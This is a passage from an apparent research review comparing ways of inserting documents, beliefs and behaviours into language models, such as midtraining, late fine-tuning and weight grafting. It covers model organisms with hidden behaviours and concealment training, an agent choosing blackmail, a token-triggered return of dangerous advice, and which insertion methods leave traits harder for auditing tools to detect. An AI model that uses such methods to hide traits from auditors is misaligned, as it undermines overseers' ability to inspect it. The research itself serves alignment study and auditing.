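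Even an arbitrary association can survive instruction tuning on 200,000 conversations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to Nemotron 3 Super's vocabulary. They midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly only in a "quarantine" context marked by that token, along with 300 million tokens of replay. They then tuned it on 200,000 ordinary conversations, about 258 million tokens, that never mentioned the new token.

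Finally, they trained the model to give dangerous advice, with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token. It gave dangerous advice 21% of the time and misbehaved in other ways 17% of the time. For a model that had the same instructions but no documents, the rates were 49% and 41%. So the token had kept its meaning and still affected how the model learned from new examples. But the result didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the training instructions could bring the bad behaviour back.

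### Why do the results disagree?

The table compares only the studies in which later training didn't directly teach the inserted trait, so it leaves out *Model Spec Midtraining* and the Gemini experiment.

| Study | Inserted content | Inserted tokens | Later training | Test | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs acting well in dilemmas | 0.5 to 5.5 billion | 2.15 million conversations, then preference pairs | Similar dilemmas | Large |
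| Cho and colleagues | Constitution | About 0.5 billion | Instruction tuning, reinforcement learning | Blackmail by an agent | Modest |
| OpenAI | AIs acting well or badly in dilemmas | 340 million | Reasoning examples, reinforcement learning | Similar dilemmas; agent tasks | Clear; none on average |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Meaning of a new token | 300 million | 200,000 conversations, then dangerous advice | Conduct without the token | Substantial |
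| Baines and colleagues | Rules for assigning crews | 190 million | 100 million tokens of instructions, then 8,192 neutral assignments | The task in the documents | Large |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Compassion for animals | 5 million | 5,000 general examples | New questions about animals | No clear advantage |

The amount of inserted text probably explains the last row, since that study used far fewer tokens than the others, but it can't explain the other rows. OpenAI inserted more text than O'Brien and colleagues or Baines and colleagues, but saw less effect outside its matching dilemmas. In the ship experiment, changing the small set of assignment examples usually mattered more than large changes in the number of documents.

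The length of post-training alone is also a poor predictor of whether inserted content survives. The meaning of a new token lasted through 200,000 conversations, while 164 examples reversed a preference. The 164 examples directly rewarded the opposite choice, whereas nothing in ordinary conversations trained the model to change what it had learned about the token. A large post-training dataset is more likely to contain some examples that reward the opposite behavior, so length may matter indirectly. This could have happened to Nemotron if its instruction data rewarded completing a task by any available means, but nobody has searched the data for such examples.

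The training method also matters, but neither instruction tuning nor reinforcement learning consistently preserves the effects of inserted content better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that ordinary instruction tuning greatly reduced compassion, while reinforcement learning with a general helpfulness score did not. In Nemotron, the difference from the control was also larger after reinforcement learning than after instruction tuning. But when Baines and colleagues taught a Gemma 4 model the neutral assignments, Charter documents raised Charter choices by 34 points with supervised examples and by only 8 with reinforcement learning. Following the Charter and comparing prices earned the same reward, so the model could learn either rule, and comparing prices may have been easier to find by trial and error. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), as Baines and colleagues summarise it, found that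 the benefits of documents about a constitution could persist through reinforcement learning. Whether inserted content keeps its effect probably depends more on what the training rewards than on whether the method is reinforcement learning.

Much of the remaining difference between the two results comes from how closely the tests resemble the documents. Tice and colleagues found a large effect on dilemmas like those in their documents. OpenAI used the same documents and found a smaller effect on the same dilemmas and no overall effect on agent tasks. But OpenAI changed the model, the amount of pretraining and the kind of post-training all at once, so we can't tell from its result which change weakened the effect on the dilemmas.

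A fact about Quillmere is fairly likely to survive post-training, since post-training data is unlikely to mention the company and knowledge of invented entities survived well in Qwen3-14B. A preference for its lenses is less likely to survive. If the inserted documents describe assistants that recommend Quillmere for its quality, but a few hundred post-training examples show an assistant choosing the cheapest supplier, the finished model might still praise Quillmere when asked and then order from another company.

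An experimenter can reduce this risk by searching the post-training data for decisions that conflict with the trait and by adding some examples that demonstrate it. The added examples are a second known source of the trait, so both twins should get the same ones.

Saving both twins after every stage and testing knowledge and behaviour separately also helps. A model that has kept the knowledge but stopped acting on it has failed as a model organism for studying the behaviour. It is still a good test case for interpretability, because a method meant to reveal what a model will do should give a different answer for this model than for one that still acts on the preference.

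## Is the content stored more naturally than after fine-tuning a finished model?

Inserting documents before post-training probably does less damage to the rest of the model than training a finished model on them. It is much less clear whether the model also stores the content more naturally, partly because "naturally" can mean several things. Here it means that the inserted content resembles what the model learned from its ordinary corpus. That gives four claims an experimenter can test:

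1. The insertion leaves no conspicuous trace in the model's activations.
2. The model's unrelated beliefs and preferences stay intact.
3. The model reasons from the content as it does from things it learned normally.
4. The same parts of the network hold it.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model trained on the Quillmere documents might answer every question about the company sensibly and still have activations that point to lighthouse lenses while it processes a weather report.

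### Does the insertion leave a trace in the activations?

In finished models, it often leaves a very clear one. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, researchers ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations:

δⱼ = average over texts of (activation at token j after fine-tuning − activation at token j before)

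This average revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Web text is rarely about cakes, so the average should have contained almost no information if training on false baking facts affected only a model's answers about cakes. When the researchers converted the differences into the tokens they most resembled, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the subject, depending on the model and the type of training. They also added an enlarged copy of the difference to a model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. When a model trained on the baking facts was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

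The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. With five prompts to each model, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind. The trace from narrow training was also strong enough to detect among the changes from chat tuning. The agent did about as well as before when the researchers compared fine-tuned assistants with their base checkpoints, even though that difference included all of post-training.

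The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting on documents that all share one subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned models' activations along δ with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting the cake documents. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is a bias that harms predictions on such text. The result for the third was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some harm.

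If this explanation is right, midtraining should leave a much weaker trace, because with one Quillmere token in 5,000, a constant tendency to represent lenses would raise the loss on nearly every batch. Replay should also weaken the trace in a finished model, and it did. Adding just 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones clearly weakened it, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But replay also made some models adopt the false facts less fully, especially a small Llama model. Early insertion therefore has less room to improve on fine-tuning with plenty of replay than on fine-tuning without any.

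*The Model Organism Lottery* provides less clear-cut evidence. It tested two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless traits: belief in false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers inserted each trait by seven methods. Three trained a finished model on synthetic documents, example conversations or preference pairs. Another three did the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh repeated the preference-training stage of OLMo's post-training with part of the data edited to fit the trait.

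A trait is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions showed it about equally often. They then applied four interpretability methods. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds activation differences during generation, as in the joke example. The other two were the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

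| What the researchers changed | How easily the methods found the trait |
|---|---|
| Built the trait into the original preference training | At or near the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering, for every trait and both models; the logit lens was an exception for Italian food |
| Mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data | Activation-oracle accuracy fell in two of eight OLMo comparisons, rose in two and hardly changed in four |
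| Used synthetic data instead of existing data for the submarine trait | Generally harder to find |
| Shuffled the training data | Little change, tested only on the baking facts |
| Trained a different model on the first model's answers | Average activation-oracle accuracy of 16%, against 41% for the models trained directly |

The first row fits the idea that a trait is harder to find if the model learns it alongside everything else. But this version of OLMo learned its trait during post-training, from preference pairs. The researchers expect even earlier insertion to make traits harder to detect, but they didn't test this. The second row conflicts with the earlier finding that replay reliably weakens the trace. Differences in the traits, the types of training data or the interpretability methods may explain the conflict.

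The last row shows why a low score is weak evidence that a model learned something in a natural way. Training a model on another model's answers is a form of late, narrow training, yet it produced some of the models whose traits were hardest to find. When the first model had learned its trait from preference pairs after post-training, activation oracles identified the trait in its imitators only 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the versions with the trait built into post-training.

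How conspicuous a trace is also depends on what an auditor can compare the model with. Most of these results rely on a copy of the model without the trait. When the researchers gave activation oracles only the trained model's activations, the oracles' accuracy for Italian food was roughly the same for every version. An experimenter who trains a Quillmere model has a matching model without the inserted content and can easily compute the difference, but an auditor of a commercial model usually has nothing comparable.

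None of these experiments measured the trace left by midtraining. To measure it, an experimenter could compute δ for a pair of midtrained twins, before and after post-training, and compare it with δ for a finished model trained on the same documents with plenty of replay.

### Do unrelated beliefs and preferences stay intact?

Nutter and colleagues found that SDF on a finished model can cause what they call reality drift, a loss of the model's ability to tell real entities from unreal ones that the documents never mention. For example, documents about Quillmere should make a model treat Quillmere as real, but they can also make it wrongly treat Sherlock Holmes as real.

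They measured it with about 150 people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. Some are real, such as penicillin, and some come from well-known fiction, such as the Millennium Falcon. Others are names the researchers made up, such as the drug "tavoxidine". The model completes sentences like "Is tavoxidine real or imaginary? It is", and its belief in the entity is the probability it gives to "real", as a share of the total for both answers. The researchers averaged this over seven wordings and several system prompts. Then:

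separation = mean belief in real entities − mean belief in unreal entities

reality drift = separation before the insertion − separation after it

The official Qwen3-14B assistant gave real entities an average 92.9% chance of being real and made-up ones 5.5%, a separation of 87.4 points. Nutter and colleagues trained four copies of it, each on documents about a different behaviour. Average separation fell to 31.4 points, a reality drift of 56 points. The trained models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the drift was almost the same size.

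The same kind of training caused less drift in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. It lowered separation by only 7 points, but also produced weaker belief in the documents' own entities. Starting each document with a masked tag reduced Qwen's average belief in made-up entities from 59% to 28%, but weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

Preferences can suffer too. Preference coherence means how decisively and consistently a model ranks options. To measure it, Nutter and colleagues ask the model to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, then fit a statistical model that gives each item a place on a common scale. From this, they calculate P(x ≻ y), the probability that the model prefers item x to item y, and average over all pairs:

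decisiveness = average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

The score measures how far the model's choices are from chance, whichever option it prefers. A pair with a 95% preference either way contributes 0.9, a 60% preference contributes 0.2, and a toss-up contributes nothing. A model trained to care about animals can therefore rank animal charities higher and keep its score. If its choices come closer to chance, the score falls, and it becomes harder to say that the model prefers anything. SDF lowered the score, which is usually multiplied by 100, from 65 to 33 in Qwen3-14B and from 85 to 42 in Llama.

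Arcadia Alignment's June 2026 note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* had already reported large drops in decisiveness in almost every public model organism it tested. These included models trained to play characters, models with emergent misalignment, and AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours. Most of them still did well on MMLU, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the change. Many had also become worse at following precise instructions.

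Some models also brought up material from their training documents without being asked. The AuditBench documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, one model answered PRISM-4's communication style. A model that had learned the same material from a few pages in a normal corpus would probably not do this.

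Readers of the note disputed how much of this was damage. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the team had trained the Qwen models in a new format without reasoning, which probably explained why they often failed to reason properly. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to speak in verse will follow precise instructions less well. This commenter thought the drop in decisiveness might be real but found most of the other evidence weak. AuditBench models also go through further training to hide their behaviour, so their problems can't all be attributed to the documents. The measurements by Nutter and colleagues are cleaner because they predate that training.

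### The same documents before and after instruction tuning

The most direct test of timing is a 2026 experiment by Nutter and colleagues. They midtrained Qwen3-14B on 39,989 documents (13.6 million tokens) about an animal-welfare trait, and also trained a finished model on the same documents. The official post-training of Qwen3-14B isn't public, so they did their own instruction tuning.

The control was trained the same way as the midtrained model, except that web text of the same length replaced each document. The late-insertion model is the finished control after further training on the documents. A fourth model, made by grafting, is the finished control with an added weight update that was learned before instruction tuning.

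Most of these figures are averages over two seeds:

| Measure | Control | Midtrained | SDF on the finished control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in entities from the documents | 53% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Belief in made-up entities | about 30% (estimated) | 5 points above control | 61% |
| Preference decisiveness | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Expression of the behaviour, out of 100 | 29 | 46 | 66 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 82% | 92% | 3% |
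| MMLU, general knowledge | 75% | 74% | 54% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81% | 86% | 62% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 7% | 47% |

The estimate for the control is inferred from how much drift grafting avoided, and it could be off by several points. Even so, late insertion raised belief in made-up entities by roughly 30 points, while midtraining raised it by only 5. Both models were equally convinced that the companies and systems in the documents were real. The midtrained model learned about them with very little reality drift, and its general abilities were about the same as the control's.

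The late-insertion model did better than both others on graduate-level science. This gain may not reflect better knowledge of science, because the control scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and may have had trouble with the answer format.

### How much of the difference comes from timing?

The midtrained model also showed the behaviour less strongly, scoring 17 points above the control on expression compared with 37 for the late-insertion model. If stronger insertion generally does more damage, part of midtraining's advantage may come from inserting the behaviour less strongly.

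The maths results argue against this as the whole explanation. Nutter and colleagues repeated the late insertion at lower learning rates, with one seed for each:

| Learning rate for late insertion | Expression | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 | 87% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 54 | 60% |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 56 | 13% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ (main setting) | 66 | 3% |

Across the three lower learning rates, expression hardly changed while maths accuracy ranged from 13% to 87%, so damage and expression can vary separately. But the same table weakens the case for midtraining, because at the lowest rate the late-insertion model still showed the behaviour more strongly than the midtrained one and was almost as good at maths. The collapse to 3% is mostly a result of the chosen learning rate, not an unavoidable effect of training a finished model. The published sweep covers only expression and maths, so it doesn't show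 whether a lower rate would also have prevented the reality drift.

A separate experiment by Nutter and colleagues suggests that weaker belief in the inserted facts doesn't always come with less drift. They trained the official Qwen3-14B assistant on five false facts, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in the 100 metres. Average belief in the facts reached 93%, and separation between real and made-up entities fell from 87 to 67 points. At an earlier checkpoint, belief was lower, at 84%, but so was separation, at 60 points. Decisiveness was about half its original value at both checkpoints.

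Replay is a more serious problem for the main comparison. The midtrained model was trained on equal amounts of documents and web text, while the late insertion's step count matches the documents alone. The two models therefore seem to differ in replay as well as timing, and replay weakens the trace that narrow training leaves in finished models. Replay may not prevent reality drift, however. The false-fact runs still lost 20 points of separation, even though they included as many ordinary texts and instruction examples, combined, as synthetic documents.

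The order of training matters too, because the midtrained model finished with 200,000 instruction examples, which could have repaired damage from the documents, while the late-insertion model finished with the documents themselves. A useful extra experiment would give the late-insertion model replay and then another round of instruction tuning. If that removed most of the drift, the advantage of midtraining would come from the instruction tuning that followed, not from how the network first stored the content.

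The control was also a poor stand-in for a commercial assistant. Its decisiveness was 18, compared with 65 for the official Qwen3-14B, so late insertion had little coherence to destroy. It also gave made-up entities about a 30% chance of being real, compared with 5.5% for the official model. More thorough post-training might widen the gap between early and late insertion, because late insertion could then do more damage, but it might also erase more of the midtrained behaviour.

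The experiment used only two seeds, one model and one behaviour, so chance could also explain some of the results. The midtrained model beat the control by 10 points on maths, although documents about animal welfare should not improve arithmetic. If differences of that size arise from variation between runs, a 5-point rise in belief in made-up entities or a 2-point drop in decisiveness is hard to distinguish from no change. The 30-point rise after late insertion is harder to attribute to chance, especially since Nutter and colleagues found drift in several other finished models. The experiment is decent evidence that midtraining can insert content with little reality drift, but weak evidence about how much better midtraining would be than a careful late insertion.

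### Does the model reason from the content normally?

A model with ordinary knowledge of Quillmere should not only believe that the company exists but also use what it knows in calculations, keep to it when challenged and notice what follows from it. Slocum and colleagues tested such abilities in 2025, calling them belief depth. They asked whether an inserted claim generalises to related tasks, whether it withstands scrutiny, and whether the model represents it internally the same way as true statements.

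Late insertion worked surprisingly well. The team implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a finished Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the claims affected the model's answers even to questions several steps removed from them. The model usually kept answering as if the claims were true, even when the prompt warned that it had recently been fine-tuned on something false and instructed it to answer from first principles. It also did so when another language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before the answer made almost no difference.

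Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less secure. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this false law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as wrong when asked to find the mistake in a text that stated it. Knowledge learned normally wouldn't usually depend so much on how the question is asked.

Slocum and colleagues first trained a linear probe on the model's activations to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. The probe mostly classified the inserted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims. In a stricter test, the researchers inserted 20 false and 20 true claims together into Llama 3.1 8B and inserted nothing about 20 other subjects. They trained probes on all but one of these subjects and tested them on the remaining one. Because some of the inserted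 claims were true, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which claims had been inserted.

These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier recent events. When the team left the inserted true claims out of the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the claims about earlier events, but still none about events after the cutoff. The successful probes may have relied partly on style. One responded to features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seems, so it may have been detecting the synthetic documents' frequent expressions of surprise.

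Quillmere is most like the claims about events after the cutoff, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts it. A finished model could therefore probably learn to reason about the company so well that early insertion would add little. Early insertion could improve more on fine-tuning for claims that conflict with common knowledge. But during pretraining or midtraining, the conflicting text in the corpus could weaken such a claim instead of helping the model integrate it.

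Slocum and colleagues had no model with early insertion, and Nutter and colleagues didn't test how theirs reasoned from the documents in indirect tasks. Nutter and colleagues' expression score comes from a language model judging answers to 200 prompts written to elicit the animal-welfare behaviour. A high score may be unnatural if the model brings up animals more readily than it would have after ordinary training. The closest evidence in favour of early insertion concerns values. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, including reflections from the first token improved choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, while including them only late didn't. But both versions received the reflections before post-training, so the result doesn't compare early insertion with SDF on a finished model.

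A test with Quillmere would need a real company for comparison. The experimenter could pick a small lens maker that appears in the corpus about as often as Quillmere, then ask the same indirect questions about both, such as which of two lighthouses could have bought the company's first lens. Paraphrased documents are important because exact repetition can teach a model to recite a fact it can't use. A smaller accuracy gap between the two companies on these questions after midtraining than after late insertion would support the claim, but equal accuracy on questions about the founding date would not.

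### Do the same parts of the network hold it?

None of these studies tests this claim, because none compares where a network stores early and late content. The probes show whether a model represents a statement the way it represents true ones, but a linear probe can give the same result for two facts that different layers retrieve.

There are only hints about how models store inserted content in general. When Nutter and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash with low-rank adapters, they found they had to adapt its feed-forward expert layers to make the model treat the documents' entities as real. Those layers therefore seem to matter for installing such beliefs, which fits the older view of feed-forward layers as a kind of memory. But this result shows which weights training had to change, and the finished model may look up entities elsewhere.

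Adapters also complicate any comparison. They restrict the update to a few directions in the layers the experimenter selects, while midtraining usually changes all the weights. If content added late were stored in unusual places, the adapter could be the cause rather than the timing. Experimenters should therefore train both models with the same adjustable weights, documents and replay.

The measurement could use activation patching. The experimenter asks the model when Quillmere was founded and saves its activations. They then ask the same question about another company and replace the activations in one layer with the saved ones. If the answer changes to 1974, that layer carries information the model needs to produce the date. Repeating this for every layer and token position gives a profile of where the information appears. The experimenter would compare Quillmere's profile in each model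 with the profiles of real companies whose founding dates the model knows equally well.

The experimenter also needs to measure how much real companies differ from each other. Suppose the profiles of any two real companies have a correlation of 0.8 on average. If midtrained Quillmere also has a correlation of 0.8 with the real companies, while late-insertion Quillmere has only 0.4, the midtrained version looks more natural. If both reach 0.8, the stage of insertion probably makes little difference to where the model retrieves the date, even if late insertion does more damage elsewhere.

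## Can the result be had without repeating post-training?

Grafting, a method proposed by Nutter and colleagues, can partly achieve the result without repeating post-training. The experimenter trains the base checkpoint once, on the documents, and adds the resulting weight update to the model the developer has already post-trained. Grafting usually does less damage than applying SDF to the finished model, but the grafted model can differ a lot from a midtrained one.

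### Adding the update afterwards

To graft Quillmere Optics onto an assistant, an experimenter would:

1. Take the base checkpoint, with weights θ_base, and train it on the Quillmere documents.
2. Subtract the original weights from the trained ones. The difference is the update, Δ. A low-rank adapter already stores this difference, so it needs no subtraction.
3. Add Δ to the weights of the finished assistant, θ_post.

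The last step can include a multiplier α, called the serving strength:

θ_graft = θ_post + αΔ

With α = 1, which Nutter and colleagues used in most experiments, this can be rewritten as

θ_graft = (θ_base + Δ) + (θ_post − θ_base)

The first bracket is the base checkpoint after midtraining on the documents. The second is the change that post-training made to the original base checkpoint. The equation is always true, since it only adds and subtracts θ_base, but it doesn't prove that grafting gives the same model as midtraining. Let P(θ) be the change that post-training makes when it starts from weights θ. Then

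midtrained model = θ_base + Δ + P(θ_base + Δ)

grafted model = θ_base + Δ + P(θ_base)

Grafting gives the same weights as midtraining followed by post-training only if post-training makes the same change whether or not the model has already trained on the documents. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base checkpoint and 0.62 in the assistant, and training the base checkpoint on the documents raises it by 0.03. Grafting adds that 0.03 to the assistant's weight, giving 0.65. In the midtrained model, post-training starts from 0.53. If it again adds 0.12, the result is also 0.65, but if it adds only 0.08, the weight ends at 0.61.

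Researchers had already used this kind of arithmetic to transfer skills. *GIFT* (2026) traces it to two methods from 2024, RE-Adapt and Chat Vector, which subtracted a base checkpoint's weights from an assistant's and added the difference to a model adapted to a new domain or language. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) added an existing post-training difference to a newer or further-pretrained base. Like grafting, *Enemray* (2026) transferred an update from the base checkpoint to the instruction-tuned model. It trained the base on text in Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect spoken in Mauritania, and added 0.7 times the resulting update to the instruction-tuned model.

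These methods need two models with matching weights and a common origin, but that may not be enough. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) found that moving updates between model versions worked best when the models were linearly connected, which roughly means that mixtures of their weights also make good models.

### How much damage does grafting avoid?

Nutter and colleagues trained the same four AuditBench behaviours into Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B by both methods. These are averages over the four behaviours, with the coherence measures defined as before:

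| Measure | Qwen: original | Qwen: SDF | Qwen: graft | Llama: original | Llama: SDF | Llama: graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the documents' entities | 25.1% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 38.5% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Separation of real from made-up entities | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Separation of real from well-known fictional entities | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
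| Preference decisiveness | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Expression of the behaviour, out of 100 | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| General capability and tool use | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Both methods led the models to treat the documents' entities as real, but grafting avoided 68% of the reality drift on made-up entities in Qwen and 78% in Llama. It protected preferences less consistently, avoiding about a third of the lost decisiveness in Qwen and almost three quarters in Llama.

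In the belief test, the two words being compared often had less than 5% of the total probability between them. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. Among the clear answers, the Qwen models treated made-up entities as real 58% of the time after SDF and 11% after grafting. This gap is larger than in the original test, so the choice of words can't explain it.

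Weaker expression is a more serious problem, especially in Llama, where grafting raised expression by only 15 points, compared with 47 for SDF. One of the four behaviours is unconditional praise for ideas from users who say they do safety research at Anthropic. The judge rated 93.5% of the SDF model's answers here as going beyond what an ordinary assistant would say, compared with only 17.5% of the grafted model's. If stronger behaviour tends to bring more damage, the grafted Llama may be more coherent partly because it learned the behaviour less fully.

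That can't explain the whole advantage, though. On Qwen, both methods produced about the same amount of praise (expression scores of 41 and 40), but separation was 77 points after grafting and 34 after SDF. This gap stayed between 37 and 44 points across three seeds and was similar for adapters of very different sizes. It shrank to 25 points when the experimenters repeated the documents for four epochs, mostly because the grafted model lost more separation.

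The grafted Llama also caught up after AuditBench's concealment training, which includes conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. The average difference in expression fell from 32 points to 2. Grafting may therefore install enough of the behaviour for a few chat examples to bring it out. The grafted models still had less reality drift and higher decisiveness after this training.

False facts allow a better comparison, because the experimenters could match how strongly the models believed them. They saved eight checkpoints of Qwen3-14B during SDF on each of the five facts. For each fact, they chose the earliest checkpoint that matched the grafted model's belief on open questions, which came between a quarter and three eighths of the way through training. These averages use all 50 questions about each fact:

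| Measure | Original | SDF, stopped early | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false facts | 10% | 84% | 82% |
| Separation of real from made-up entities | 87 | 60 | 81 |
| Preference decisiveness | 65 | 33 | 60 |
| General capability and tool use | 79 | 66 | 78 |

At nearly equal levels of inserted belief, grafting was much better on every other measure. Nutter and colleagues also matched the models by scaling down the finished SDF adapter instead of stopping training early. That reduced some of SDF's damage, but separation was still only 69 and decisiveness about 38. This is the best evidence that grafting does less damage for the same level of belief, though it covers only one model and five facts.

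The advantage was smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, partly because SDF did less damage there. Grafting reduced decisiveness from 68 to 63, compared with 57 under SDF, and left separation at 80 points instead of 77. Belief and expression were slightly stronger in the grafted model, so it didn't preserve coherence by learning less. The comparison covered one behaviour and one training seed.

### Which checkpoint should supply the update?

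If moving an update between checkpoints were enough to protect a model, an update learned after instruction tuning should also work. Nutter and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3 32B. Two branches of the model, Instruct and Think, start from the same midtrained checkpoint. Instruct is an ordinary assistant, while Think reasons before it answers.

The team trained an animal-welfare adapter at the midtrained checkpoint and another after each post-training stage of both branches. They then added each adapter to every checkpoint in its branch, including two from partway through Think's reinforcement learning. On the final checkpoints, the results were:

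| Measure | No update | Update from before instruction tuning | Updates from later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct: decisiveness | 61 | 63 | 32–44 |
| Instruct: separation | 72 | 70 | 42–49 |
| Think: decisiveness | 33 | 35 | 18–22 |
| Think: separation | 35 | 32 | 18–20 |

Only the update learned before instruction tuning preserved coherence. An update learned just after instruction tuning did far more damage, even when the researchers moved it to a later checkpoint. The pattern also held on the earlier checkpoints of both branches, so the update didn't have to be relearned each time post-training advanced.

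But on the final Instruct model, the graft largely failed to install the intended belief. It raised the model's probability that the documents' entities were real from 24% to only 48%, compared with 93% for SDF on that checkpoint. In free answers, the grafted model never treated them as real, while the SDF model did 90% of the time. Expression was also lower, at 42 compared with 57 for SDF. Some of the preserved coherence may reflect a weaker update.

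The Think branch is a somewhat fairer comparison because expression was similar, at 51 for the graft and 55 for SDF. Belief in the documents' entities reached 74% after grafting and 89% after SDF. The gap was much larger in free answers, at 10% after grafting and 100% after SDF. The original Think model also did poorly on the belief test, giving made-up entities a 42% chance of being real. The lineage experiment therefore supports training before instruction tuning, but it doesn't show how much coherence a fully effective Olmo graft would preserve.

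Increasing the strength until the graft matches SDF would help settle this. A similar test is possible with *Graft organisms*, a set of published adapters for the smaller Olmo 3 7B. It includes an adapter trained at the end of the main pretraining stage and code for adding it to the finished Instruct model. Its documentation mentions strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2.

Updates learned after post-training aren't always harder to transfer. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) compressed post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and moved the resulting weight changes to other versions, where they transferred about as well as changes learned from the base model. The experiment measured task performance, not coherence, so the training stage may matter more for side effects than for whether an update transfers at all.

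### How close is a graft to real midtraining?

The four-arm Qwen3-14B experiment tests the assumption behind grafting almost directly. Let θ_mix be the base checkpoint after training on documents and replay, and θ_control the checkpoint after training on ordinary text alone. Nutter and colleagues instruction-tuned the control, then added θ_mix − θ_control to the result. Subtracting the control's weights removes what the model learned from ordinary text, leaving an estimate of what the documents changed. The two models are therefore

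midtrained model = θ_mix + P(θ_mix)

grafted model = θ_mix + P(θ_control)

Both contain the same document training and differ only in the change made by instruction tuning. If that change were independent of the documents, the models would be the same. They weren't:

| Measure | Midtrained | Graft |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of the behaviour, out of 100 | 46 | 72 |
| Belief in made-up entities | about 35% | 50% |
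| Preference decisiveness | 16 | 14 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 92% | 65% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 74% | 64% |
| Harmless requests refused | 7% | 32% |

On every measure except expression, the graft fell between the midtrained model and SDF on the finished control. It avoided SDF's near-total loss of maths ability but was still clearly damaged compared with the midtrained model. On expression, it was further from the midtrained model than SDF was.

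Instruction tuning evidently changes a model differently when the model has already trained on the documents. In this experiment, it seems to have weakened the new behaviour and repaired some of the side effects. A graft has neither effect, because it adds the documents' full update after instruction tuning.

Subtracting the control's update was worthwhile. A simpler graft, which added everything learned from both documents and replay, expressed the behaviour slightly more strongly but scored only 56% on maths and 9.5 on decisiveness. Subtracting the update requires an extra training run on ordinary text, which also provides a matched control.

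### Why the Nemotron graft is a poor forecast

Nutter and colleagues used the same subtraction with the released Nemotron Super checkpoints. They took the difference between the constitution and control models before instruction tuning and added it to the post-trained control. The resulting model chose blackmail in 1.2% of samples after instruction tuning and 0.2% after reinforcement learning. The model that had actually been midtrained chose blackmail in about a third of samples at both stages, because the effect of its midtraining had eroded by then.

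In the grafted model, the constitutional documents almost eliminated blackmail. In the real pipeline, they reduced it only modestly compared with the control. The graft correctly predicted the direction of the effect but greatly overestimated its size, because its update had not gone through the training that weakened the real one. The grafted model behaved much like the midtrained model before instruction tuning.

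The grafted model also had side effects that midtraining largely avoided. After instruction tuning, it gave well-known fictional entities a 17% chance of being real, compared with 8% for the midtrained model. It scored 54 on decisiveness, slightly below the midtrained model's 57 and the control's 62. But it averaged 98 out of 100 on three other alignment tests, compared with 94 for the midtrained model and 93 for the control.

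Grafting can also underestimate the documents' effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, documents sometimes changed what a model learned from later example conversations. If an experimenter adds the documents' update after those conversations, the documents can't change what the model learns from them. Documents that have little effect when grafted might still have a larger effect in midtraining. Grafts are therefore more useful for finding promising documents than for ruling documents out, and an experimenter still has to run post-training to find out which effects remain afterward.

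### Choosing the strength and the order

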